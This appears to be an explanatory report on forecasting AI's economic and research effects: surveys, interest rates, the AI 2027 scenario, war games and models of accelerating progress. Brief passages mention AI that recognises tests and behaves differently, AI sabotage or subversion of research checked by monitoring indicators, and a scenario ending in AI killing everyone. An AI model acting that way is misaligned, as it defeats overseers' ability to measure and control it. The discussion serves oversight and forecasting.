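*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports the largest survey of economists on this subject, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In the survey, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public forecast the American economy. About half of the AI experts worked in industry and half in policy.

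They also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI can do years of research in months or days, and robots can work in almost any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

| Median forecast for the United States | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
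|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour share, 2050 | 50% | 45% | 40% |

The two groups differ most over the long run. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one that grows by 5.3% almost triples. Both groups were very uncertain. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80% chance that growth would be between 1% and 7%, and the median AI expert between 2.3% and 9.3%. Both ranges are far below the 30% a year that some growth models predict.

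Economists mainly argued that companies take decades to make full use of a new technology, as they did with electricity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, respondents who expected the fastest growth by 2030 tended to think that scientific breakthroughs would outweigh these obstacles.

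Much of the dispute is about how much people will use AI rather than what it will be able to do. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research institute, modelled an "extreme" case in which AI actually performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15% a year. That case illustrates a possibility and isn't a forecast, but its large difference from the economists' expectations shows how much depends on adoption.

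Karger and colleagues also tried to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, and disagreement about which scenario was likely for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

This is evidence that economists and AI researchers would disagree about growth even if they agreed about AI. But the rapid scenario covers everything from AI slightly better than the best people to superintelligence, so economists may have imagined very different systems. The survey also showed charts of past growth, which may have drawn forecasts towards the historical trend.

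The groups differ more over policy. Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Economists preferred retraining, which 72% supported, although several doubted that it could keep up with automation in the rapid scenario. On average, economists predicted that retraining would raise the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by one point in the rapid scenario.

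### How well the panels have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters every month. Many of the experts' forecasts of AI capabilities have already proved too cautious.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard coding problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. One reader commented that 33% was only five of 15 problems, so luck may have played a part.

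In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Mathematics also moved faster than the panel expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these seven problems carries a $1 million prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year later.

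Forecasters can underestimate AI and still be right about the economy. US economic growth in 2026 will probably be 2.6%, very close to the economists' median. Wall Street firms expect growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, and Goldman Sachs doesn't expect AI to start displacing workers faster until at least 2028, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). These figures don't test the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario.

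The panel also expects AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. This implies about a 20% chance by 2039 overall. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel's definition is stricter, requiring AI to outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, but this can hardly explain a gap of more than a decade.

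Question wording can make a panel's forecasts misleading too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the panel had to choose between only three scenarios for 2030. Another critic's comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the institute had presented the answers as probabilities when it hadn't asked for any. The institute then changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. That is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because if everyone were certain that exactly 23% would choose that scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

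### What the panel expects to go wrong

In May and June 2026, the panel turned to security and government. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
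| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Experts expected reported losses, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to more than double even if AI progressed slowly. With rapid progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Both optimists and pessimists about catastrophe thought faster progress was more dangerous because it left society less time to adapt.

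The median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its export-control order against Anthropic, suspending foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't meet the question's criteria because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecast can therefore be correct on the question as written even if the forecaster misjudged how soon governments would act.

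### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so market prices may be better evidence of their beliefs than surveys are. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that if investors expected explosive growth soon, real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) would already be high.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If many people think this way, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. Expecting human extinction has the same effect, because there is no point in saving for a future that nobody will live to see. A standard formula for the first effect is

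Real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

Actual rates are far lower. The Business Times reports that American mortgage rates are nearly 7% and that forecasters expect underlying inflation of about 2.5% in late 2027. Borrowers therefore pay roughly 4.5% after inflation, and part of that covers the lender's costs and risks. Most economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates soon, but the aim would be to control inflation.

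Chow and colleagues found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, which supports their argument. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American interest rates tended to fall after AI companies released major models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth was coming, rates should have risen.

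Interest rates are good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is very likely soon, but investors may still take the possibility seriously. In the example above, suppose investors saw a 10% chance that growth would be 30% a year for the next decade and a 90% chance that it would stay at 2%. The ten-year real interest rate would be about 4%, only one point higher than if they were sure of 2% growth. Government borrowing or spending on data centres could also raise rates by that much.

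The formula also assumes that most savers share in the growth. If people expect AI to take their jobs while its owners get rich, they may save more, which pushes rates down. Investors may also want to own as much as possible before AGI if they think they won't be able to catch up later by earning wages. And investors who expect explosive growth may not bet heavily on it, because they could lose money for years before being proved right.

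Finally, investors may simply be wrong. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel follow AI closely, and they still underestimated it.

### How "AI 2027" was built

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. *AI 2027* was written by a team that included Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. They wrote it one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and drew on past trends, about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people. In one of its two endings, AI companies keep racing and AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

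Two models supported the dates. One of them, the takeoff model, covered the period after AI became a superhuman coder. For each later milestone, the team estimated how long people would need to reach it without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work. They thought people would need 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human researchers to AI that is far better than any of them. But they expected AI to speed up research 25-fold at the start of this stage and 250-fold by the end, which would shorten the stage to about four months.

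These figures were mostly the team's own judgements. If AI sped up research only a tenth as much, the same stage would take about three years. The model also assumes that AI's contribution grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, the condition for acceleration explained earlier.

The timelines model, which estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, attracted more criticism. It extrapolated METR's time horizons, and in one version each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. In 2025, a physicist writing as titotal pointed out that the forecast therefore hardly depended on what AI could already do, since a system starting with 15-second tasks would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one starting with 15-minute tasks.

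The team justified the curve by arguing that longer tasks may require fewer and fewer new skills. AI that can complete a one-year project may need to learn very little to complete a two-year project. But titotal argued that past data gave the curve little support. The doubling time has since shortened from about seven months to three. This supports some acceleration, but a single switch to faster exponential growth would also explain it.

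The later AI Futures model, from December 2025, simulated the research loop more directly. It included coding, computing power for experiments and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. This addressed some of the criticism, but the team still had to guess several of the most important numbers.

### "AI 2027" and the events of 2026

The scenario got the general direction of 2026 right, but not every event.

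| In "AI 2027" | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| In early 2026, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster | METR's estimates imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 60% faster by October |
| In mid-2026, China brings its AI research under central control | No comparable step is publicly known |
| In late 2026, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Jobs for young people had fallen in exposed occupations, but the cause is disputed |
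| In March 2027, AI becomes a superhuman coder | Still to be seen |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the team with predicting the rapid takeover of coding agents in early 2026, and something like the US government's dispute with Anthropic over Fable. Alexander helped write the scenario, so he is not a neutral judge. In a less favorable review of its own predictions for 2025, the team found that progress on the quantities it could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

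A few accurate predictions don't make the rest of the scenario likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Writing the steps down is still useful because it exposes gaps. For example, if a company in the scenario hides its best model, the writer has to explain how the company pays for its chips without selling access to that model.

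Scenarios can also change the events they describe. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If readers act on a warning and avoid the outcome, the scenario will look wrong even though it was useful.

### A plan for 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which presents a scenario called "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and gives people a decade to make AI safe and spread its benefits.

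Even in this slower future, *AI 2027's author returns* describes economic growth "roughly doubling every year", which probably means that the economy itself doubles. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. By contrast, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even after rapid AI progress. These economies are so different that a policy suited to one could be almost useless in the other.

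The plan's weakest step is probably verification, because each government would have to believe that the other had no hidden project. The scenario is a reasonable way to work out what such a deal would require, but it is little evidence that the two governments would sign it.

Another approach is to write several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* sets out five, with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one organisation dominates or several compete. Readers are less likely to mistake one of ten endings for a forecast, but each story gets less detail, and the exercise doesn't show which is most likely.

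### What players do in war games

In a war game, people make decisions while others respond to them. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game, teams play the United States, China and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They choose policies and research projects, and facilitators decide the outcomes.

The game's facilitators drew lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the situation less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Governments also struggled to align companies' interests with their own. AI capabilities could change so quickly that earlier plans no longer made sense.

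Each of RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises focuses on a single crisis. Participants usually play senior American officials at a National Security Council meeting. A facilitator acting as the national security adviser presents an emergency involving advanced AI, and the group has about two hours to work out what is happening and recommend a response to the president. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, which works out to about 13 players per run. RAND has since run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

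*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each crisis is also meant to signal that the world is moving towards transformative AI, so players have to deal with the emergency and think about what may come next. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of another of the scenarios.

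The games can reveal what a government lacks. After a game about AI and biological threats, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to track the spread of dangerous capabilities, better early warning of outbreaks and more intelligence work. It also suggested preparing "playbooks" so that officials wouldn't have to invent a response during the crisis. This advice fits the experience of 2026, when the organisations that responded fastest were those that already had the power to act.

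War games can't show how often something would happen in reality. If teams raced in 40 of 43 games, that wouldn't mean a 93% chance of a real race. The designers choose the rules, the facilitators judge the results, and players may take risks because nobody gets hurt. A two-hour game also leaves out the months of staff work, lobbying and public argument that can change a government's mind.

The games are also not fully independent of the scenarios. The *AI 2027* team used war games to decide what its characters would do, so when a game and the scenario both end in a race, they may partly reflect the same assumptions. A better test would give different groups of players the same crisis but vary one condition, such as whether the two governments can inspect each other's data centres. If players raced much less often when inspections were allowed, that would be some evidence that inspections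 help, at least among people playing the game.

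## How to forecast a transition that may not be gradual

Scenarios and war games can show how a transition might unfold, but not how likely it is. To estimate that, a forecaster can map the feedback loops, work out what would make each one accelerate, and simulate them under a range of plausible assumptions. The results usually fall into distinct regimes, such as steady progress and runaway progress. The forecaster decides in advance what evidence would distinguish these regimes, and revises the odds as that evidence arrives.

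### Drawing the loops and their delays

Cunningham and colleagues draw each loop as a set of arrows. Each arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each route from better software to faster software research, then add the products. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates.

Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up software research by 0.8%. Through better AI, the 1% rise then speeds up research by 0.4% (0.5 × 0.8). Existing software also affects research directly, because researchers can build on it but have already found the easiest ideas. If the net direct effect is another 0.5%, the total is 0.9%, which is less than the original 1% rise, so growth fades. If better agents raise the 0.8% to 1.2%, the total becomes 1.1%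 and growth accelerates.

The next step is to write a delay on each arrow. If software efficiency doubles every six months and a chip factory takes three years to build, software becomes 64 times as efficient before the factory makes its first chip.

The diagram should also show where loops compete. An AI company that moves 40 of every 100 chips from serving customers to research speeds up its software loop, but it gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. Someone who forecasts the two loops separately could count those 40 chips twice.

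### Telling a self-amplifying loop from fast progress

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much an AI advance helps later research with how much harder the remaining problems have become.

Suppose an advance could make research 3% more productive, but only half of AI's extra work gets through testing and into the next model, so the real gain is 1.5%. If the remaining problems are 1% harder, the reproduction number, which is the ratio of these two percentages, is 1.5. The effect of a small advance grows with each development cycle if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

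The share of AI agents' work that reaches the next model can fall as AI improves, because another part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. If staff can review 100 code changes a day and agents go from producing 80 to 800, most of the extra changes are never used in the next model.

In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, adding chips or researchers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, because the company gains from new ideas faster but also uses up the easy ones faster. The length of the development cycle limits how quickly a loop can amplify. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect of an advance can grow by at most 50% per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles and about fivefold with three-month cycles. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether a loop is self-amplifying.

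Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. Without any feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a date he chose to match expert surveys.

| Feedback | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak (reproduction number always below 1) | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate (briefly above 1) | 13 | 12 |
| Strong | 8 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because Burtsev had no direct estimates for most of the inputs. But they show that passing the threshold isn't all that matters. Even weak feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. With moderate feedback, the reproduction number falls back below 1 well before AGI arrives, but AI keeps the lead it gained.

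Companies can also amplify each other's progress. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Together they reach 1.2, which a forecaster who studied one company at a time would miss.

To use the framework, forecasters need to know how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next model, how long each cycle takes, how quickly problems get harder, and how much companies learn from each other. Existing data don't separate these quantities, so the framework is a good guide to what to measure but can't yet show whether AI research is above or below 1.

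### Replacing single guesses with ranges

A small error in an input matters most near a threshold. An example is the equation that Chan and colleagues used for fully automated research, with a first doubling of efficiency in 4.5 months. If the returns to research effort (r) are about 1.39, their central value, efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months. If r is 1.1, this takes five and a half years, and if r is 1.01, it takes 54 years.

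*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a published range for r of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 and finds a 74% chance that r is above 1. Even if it is, there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 produce waits of any length. A forecaster should therefore give the chance of reaching a milestone by each date, not an average date.

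The forecaster can get these chances from a larger model by running it thousands of times with random inputs, as Sytsma did. Some inputs have to vary together because a financial crash, for example, would probably reduce both hiring and chip purchases.

Forecasters can also use the simulation to decide what to measure next. In Tadepalli's simulation, learning how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

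### An illustrative example with three regimes

Suppose a forecaster measures the next four years of AI progress in years at the old pace. The weights below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Regime | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 55% |
| Doubled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Accelerating | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 20% |

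The median forecast is 4 years of progress, and the mean is 10.2. The median does not reflect the accelerating regime, which is the least likely of the three but contributes 59% of the mean. A government that planned for 10.2 years of progress would be preparing for an outcome that occurs in none of the regimes. It would do better to make a plan for each, and to start early on precautions that would take too long once progress had accelerated.

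The summary figures are also sensitive to the weights. Moving ten percentage points from the steady regime to the accelerating one raises the mean from 10.2 to 12.8 and the median from 4 to 8.

The doubled and accelerating regimes look identical in the first year. A forecaster who became certain that the pace had doubled would rule out the steady regime, leaving a 56% chance of the doubled regime and a 44% chance of the accelerating one. METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic similarly doesn't show whether the pace will level off or keep increasing.

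A lasting change of pace can matter as much as an acceleration. A single tenfold speed-up, an example from Ord, would bring 40 years of progress in four years, more than in the accelerating regime above.

### Why past data fit several futures

Very different curves can fit the same data on past progress, which makes it hard to identify the regime by curve fitting. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of task that AI can complete without first reasoning in writing. An exponential curve accounted for 87% of the variation between models, and a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date, accounted for 82%. Refitting the curves to randomly resampled data showed that the hyperbola's date was very sensitive to noise.

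A curve that levels off can also fit METR's time horizons well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the data for models released up to November 2025. In their fit, growth had already begun to slow in June 2025. They accepted that the data alone couldn't rule out continued exponential growth.

Later models have exceeded that curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its midpoint height. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve should have leveled off below about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, and even the low end of METR's range for it was 5 hours.

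Ge and colleagues' broader, more durable argument is that an exponential trend may consist of several S-curves, with one technology taking over when another slows down. For example, reasoning models may have taken over when gains from larger training runs weakened. If so, the trend lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new technologies, and the curve doesn't show in advance when they will stop.

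Forecasts also depend on the equations used to make them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumed that time horizons don't grow super-exponentially and that AI never takes over the last part of research. The AI Futures Project allowed for both possibilities and expected faster progress. Rebuilding its model also moved its own dates by years. Forecasters therefore benefit from running several equations and reporting how far the results differ.

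Ord shows that better data wouldn't entirely solve this problem. Unless we assume an equation, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because later returns could be much higher or lower. He still treats strong returns as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests watching whether returns are rising and how far the generation time can fall.

### When the measuring stick runs out

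Benchmarks are least reliable when models are close to solving them. METR's time-horizon tasks had this problem by early 2026. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimates that the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. Models solved part of a set of longer tasks before METR and Epoch AI had finished building it, according to a METR employee's reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*.

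With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 40%. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

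Measurement errors can look like a change in trend. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 6 to 12 hours in three months, which implies a doubling time of three months. If the second figure should be 8.4 hours, the doubling time is really about six months. METR also warns that it may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all, so the latest points on the chart may be missing as well as noisy.

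### Choosing indicators that separate the regimes

A good indicator is much more likely to appear in one regime than in the others. Suppose an indicator, such as a second doubling of the measured pace, has a 5% chance of appearing in the steady regime, 10% in the doubled regime and 80% in the accelerating one. Out of 2,000 imagined futures with the weights above, it appears in 55 steady ones, 50 doubled ones and 320 accelerating ones. Seeing it should therefore raise a forecaster's probability of the accelerating regime from 20% to about 75% (320 out of 425).

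If the indicator doesn't appear, that chance falls to about 5%, and the mean forecast falls from 24 years of progress to 6.5.

By contrast, the share of code that AI writes would probably rise in all three regimes, so a further rise should barely change the odds. Some popular milestones have the same problem. Researchers interviewed in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) most often named coding ability as something that would change their minds, and one suggested AI that could write 10,000 correct lines. AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, but the dispute over runaway progress continues.

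*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how much research AI does, how fast AI improves and whether people can still oversee it.

| Indicator | What a change could show | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | How much research AI could do | Easy |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still add something | Moderate |
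| Tests of whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage by AI | How well staff can oversee AI | Hard |
| Tests for cheating, deception or sabotage | How much oversight AI needs | Easy |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | The pace of progress | Moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI and productivity | Which tasks and teams AI helps most | Easy |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | How far staff rely on AI's judgement | Hard |
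| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking AI | Moderate |
| Share of AI's work with defects | Whether errors get past reviewers | Hard |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | Hard |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people do the work | Moderate |
| How a company divides its computing power | A shift towards running AI researchers | Fairly easy |
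| Computing's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing staff | Fairly easy |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much AI does unsupervised | Fairly easy |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the indicators together. A larger role for AI in major decisions and a rise in the share of its work with defects are more worrying together than either change alone. Only a few of the indicators could do much to distinguish the three regimes. The fall in computing power needed for a given score is probably the most useful, because forecasters can check whether it speeds up from one generation of models to the next. But they can't infer the cause from a speed-up alone, since larger training runs can also make some methods more efficient.

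Some of the most useful data are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. The data they propose collecting include how computing power is divided, computing's share of spending, and attempts by AI to subvert research. In a later paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues found that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

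Any indicator can become less reliable once decisions depend on it. Developers can train models on a test, and some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A company that has promised stronger security once progress doubles, as Anthropic had, has a reason to prefer a method that gives a figure of 1.9, just below the threshold. Outside auditors can help by choosing the method before they see the results and keeping some test questions secret.

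Frequent measurements of small improvements are more useful than occasional measurements of large ones. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell steady from accelerating progress with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs about nine. By then, less than two of the expected 19 months remain before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement adds only 1%, their formula gives about 130 improvements, but around 60% of the time is left. Real observers would need longer, because the calculation assumes they know the starting pace and exactly what acceleration to look for.

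### Economic and political indicators

AI takes time to affect indicators outside the AI companies, and publishing the results takes more time. The table gives rough judgements of both delays.

| Indicator | What it could show | Delay before AI affects it | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price of AI chips | Demand growing faster than supply | Weeks | Days |
| AI companies' revenue | Customers paying for better AI | Months | One to three months |
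| Investment in data centres | What investors expect | Months | One to three months |
| Hiring of beginners in exposed jobs | AI doing entry-level work | One to three years | One to several months |
| National productivity | AI spreading through the economy | Several years | One to two months |
| Labour share | Income moving from workers to owners | Several years | About two months |
| Serious incident reports | AI getting round safeguards | Days | Up to 15 days in California, often longer for the public |
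| Emergency government orders | Officials seeing an urgent danger | Days to weeks | Usually none |
| New laws | Lasting political concern | Months to years | None |

If AI research accelerated today and employers took two years to change their hiring, the length of task AI can complete could double eight times before the jobs data changed, assuming one doubling every three months. Stable jobs data are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration inside AI companies, and so are surveys of managers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

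The fast indicators are harder to interpret. Chip prices rise when demand grows, but also when a factory closes. An investment boom may reflect investors' hopes rather than results. Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, but it can also grow quickly in the steady regime as more customers adopt existing models.

Political indicators can affect the outcome they are used to forecast. An emergency order is a sign that officials are alarmed, but it may also slow AI progress, so a forecaster needs to add it to the diagram as a balancing loop with its own delay. The absence of new laws is weak evidence that AI progress hasn't sped up, since governments may not react any faster when it does.

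### Updating, keeping score and acting in time

Each piece of evidence should count only once. In the three-regime example, a second, independent indicator with the same odds would raise the chance of the accelerating regime from 75% to 97%. A second news article about the same METR report would not justify that increase. A forecaster also shouldn't give any serious possibility a weight of zero, because no amount of evidence could then raise it.

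It may take years to learn which regime we are in, so forecasters need smaller questions with answers every few months. For each question, they should write down the probability, the deadline and the source they will use to decide the answer. The indicator in the example had a 21% overall chance of appearing. If a forecaster gives each of 20 separate events a chance of about 20%, about four should happen.

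Forecasts are often scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The *AI 2027* team has published a comparison of its predictions with actual events, which makes its later forecasts easier to judge.

Forecasting scores can mislead when the most important event is rare. Suppose an abrupt acceleration has a 5% chance of starting each year. There is a 77% chance that it won't have started after five years, and in that case a forecaster who always said 0% will have a better score than one who correctly said 5%. A good record in calm years is therefore little evidence that a forecaster would recognise an abrupt change.

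Waiting for certainty could also leave too little time to act. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes 12 months to prepare and must have a 95% chance of being ready before the model reaches infinity. If efficiency improves in doublings and the returns to research match Chan and colleagues' values, preparation has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling time has already fallen to 4.5 months when AI takes over all the research, so preparation would have to start before then.
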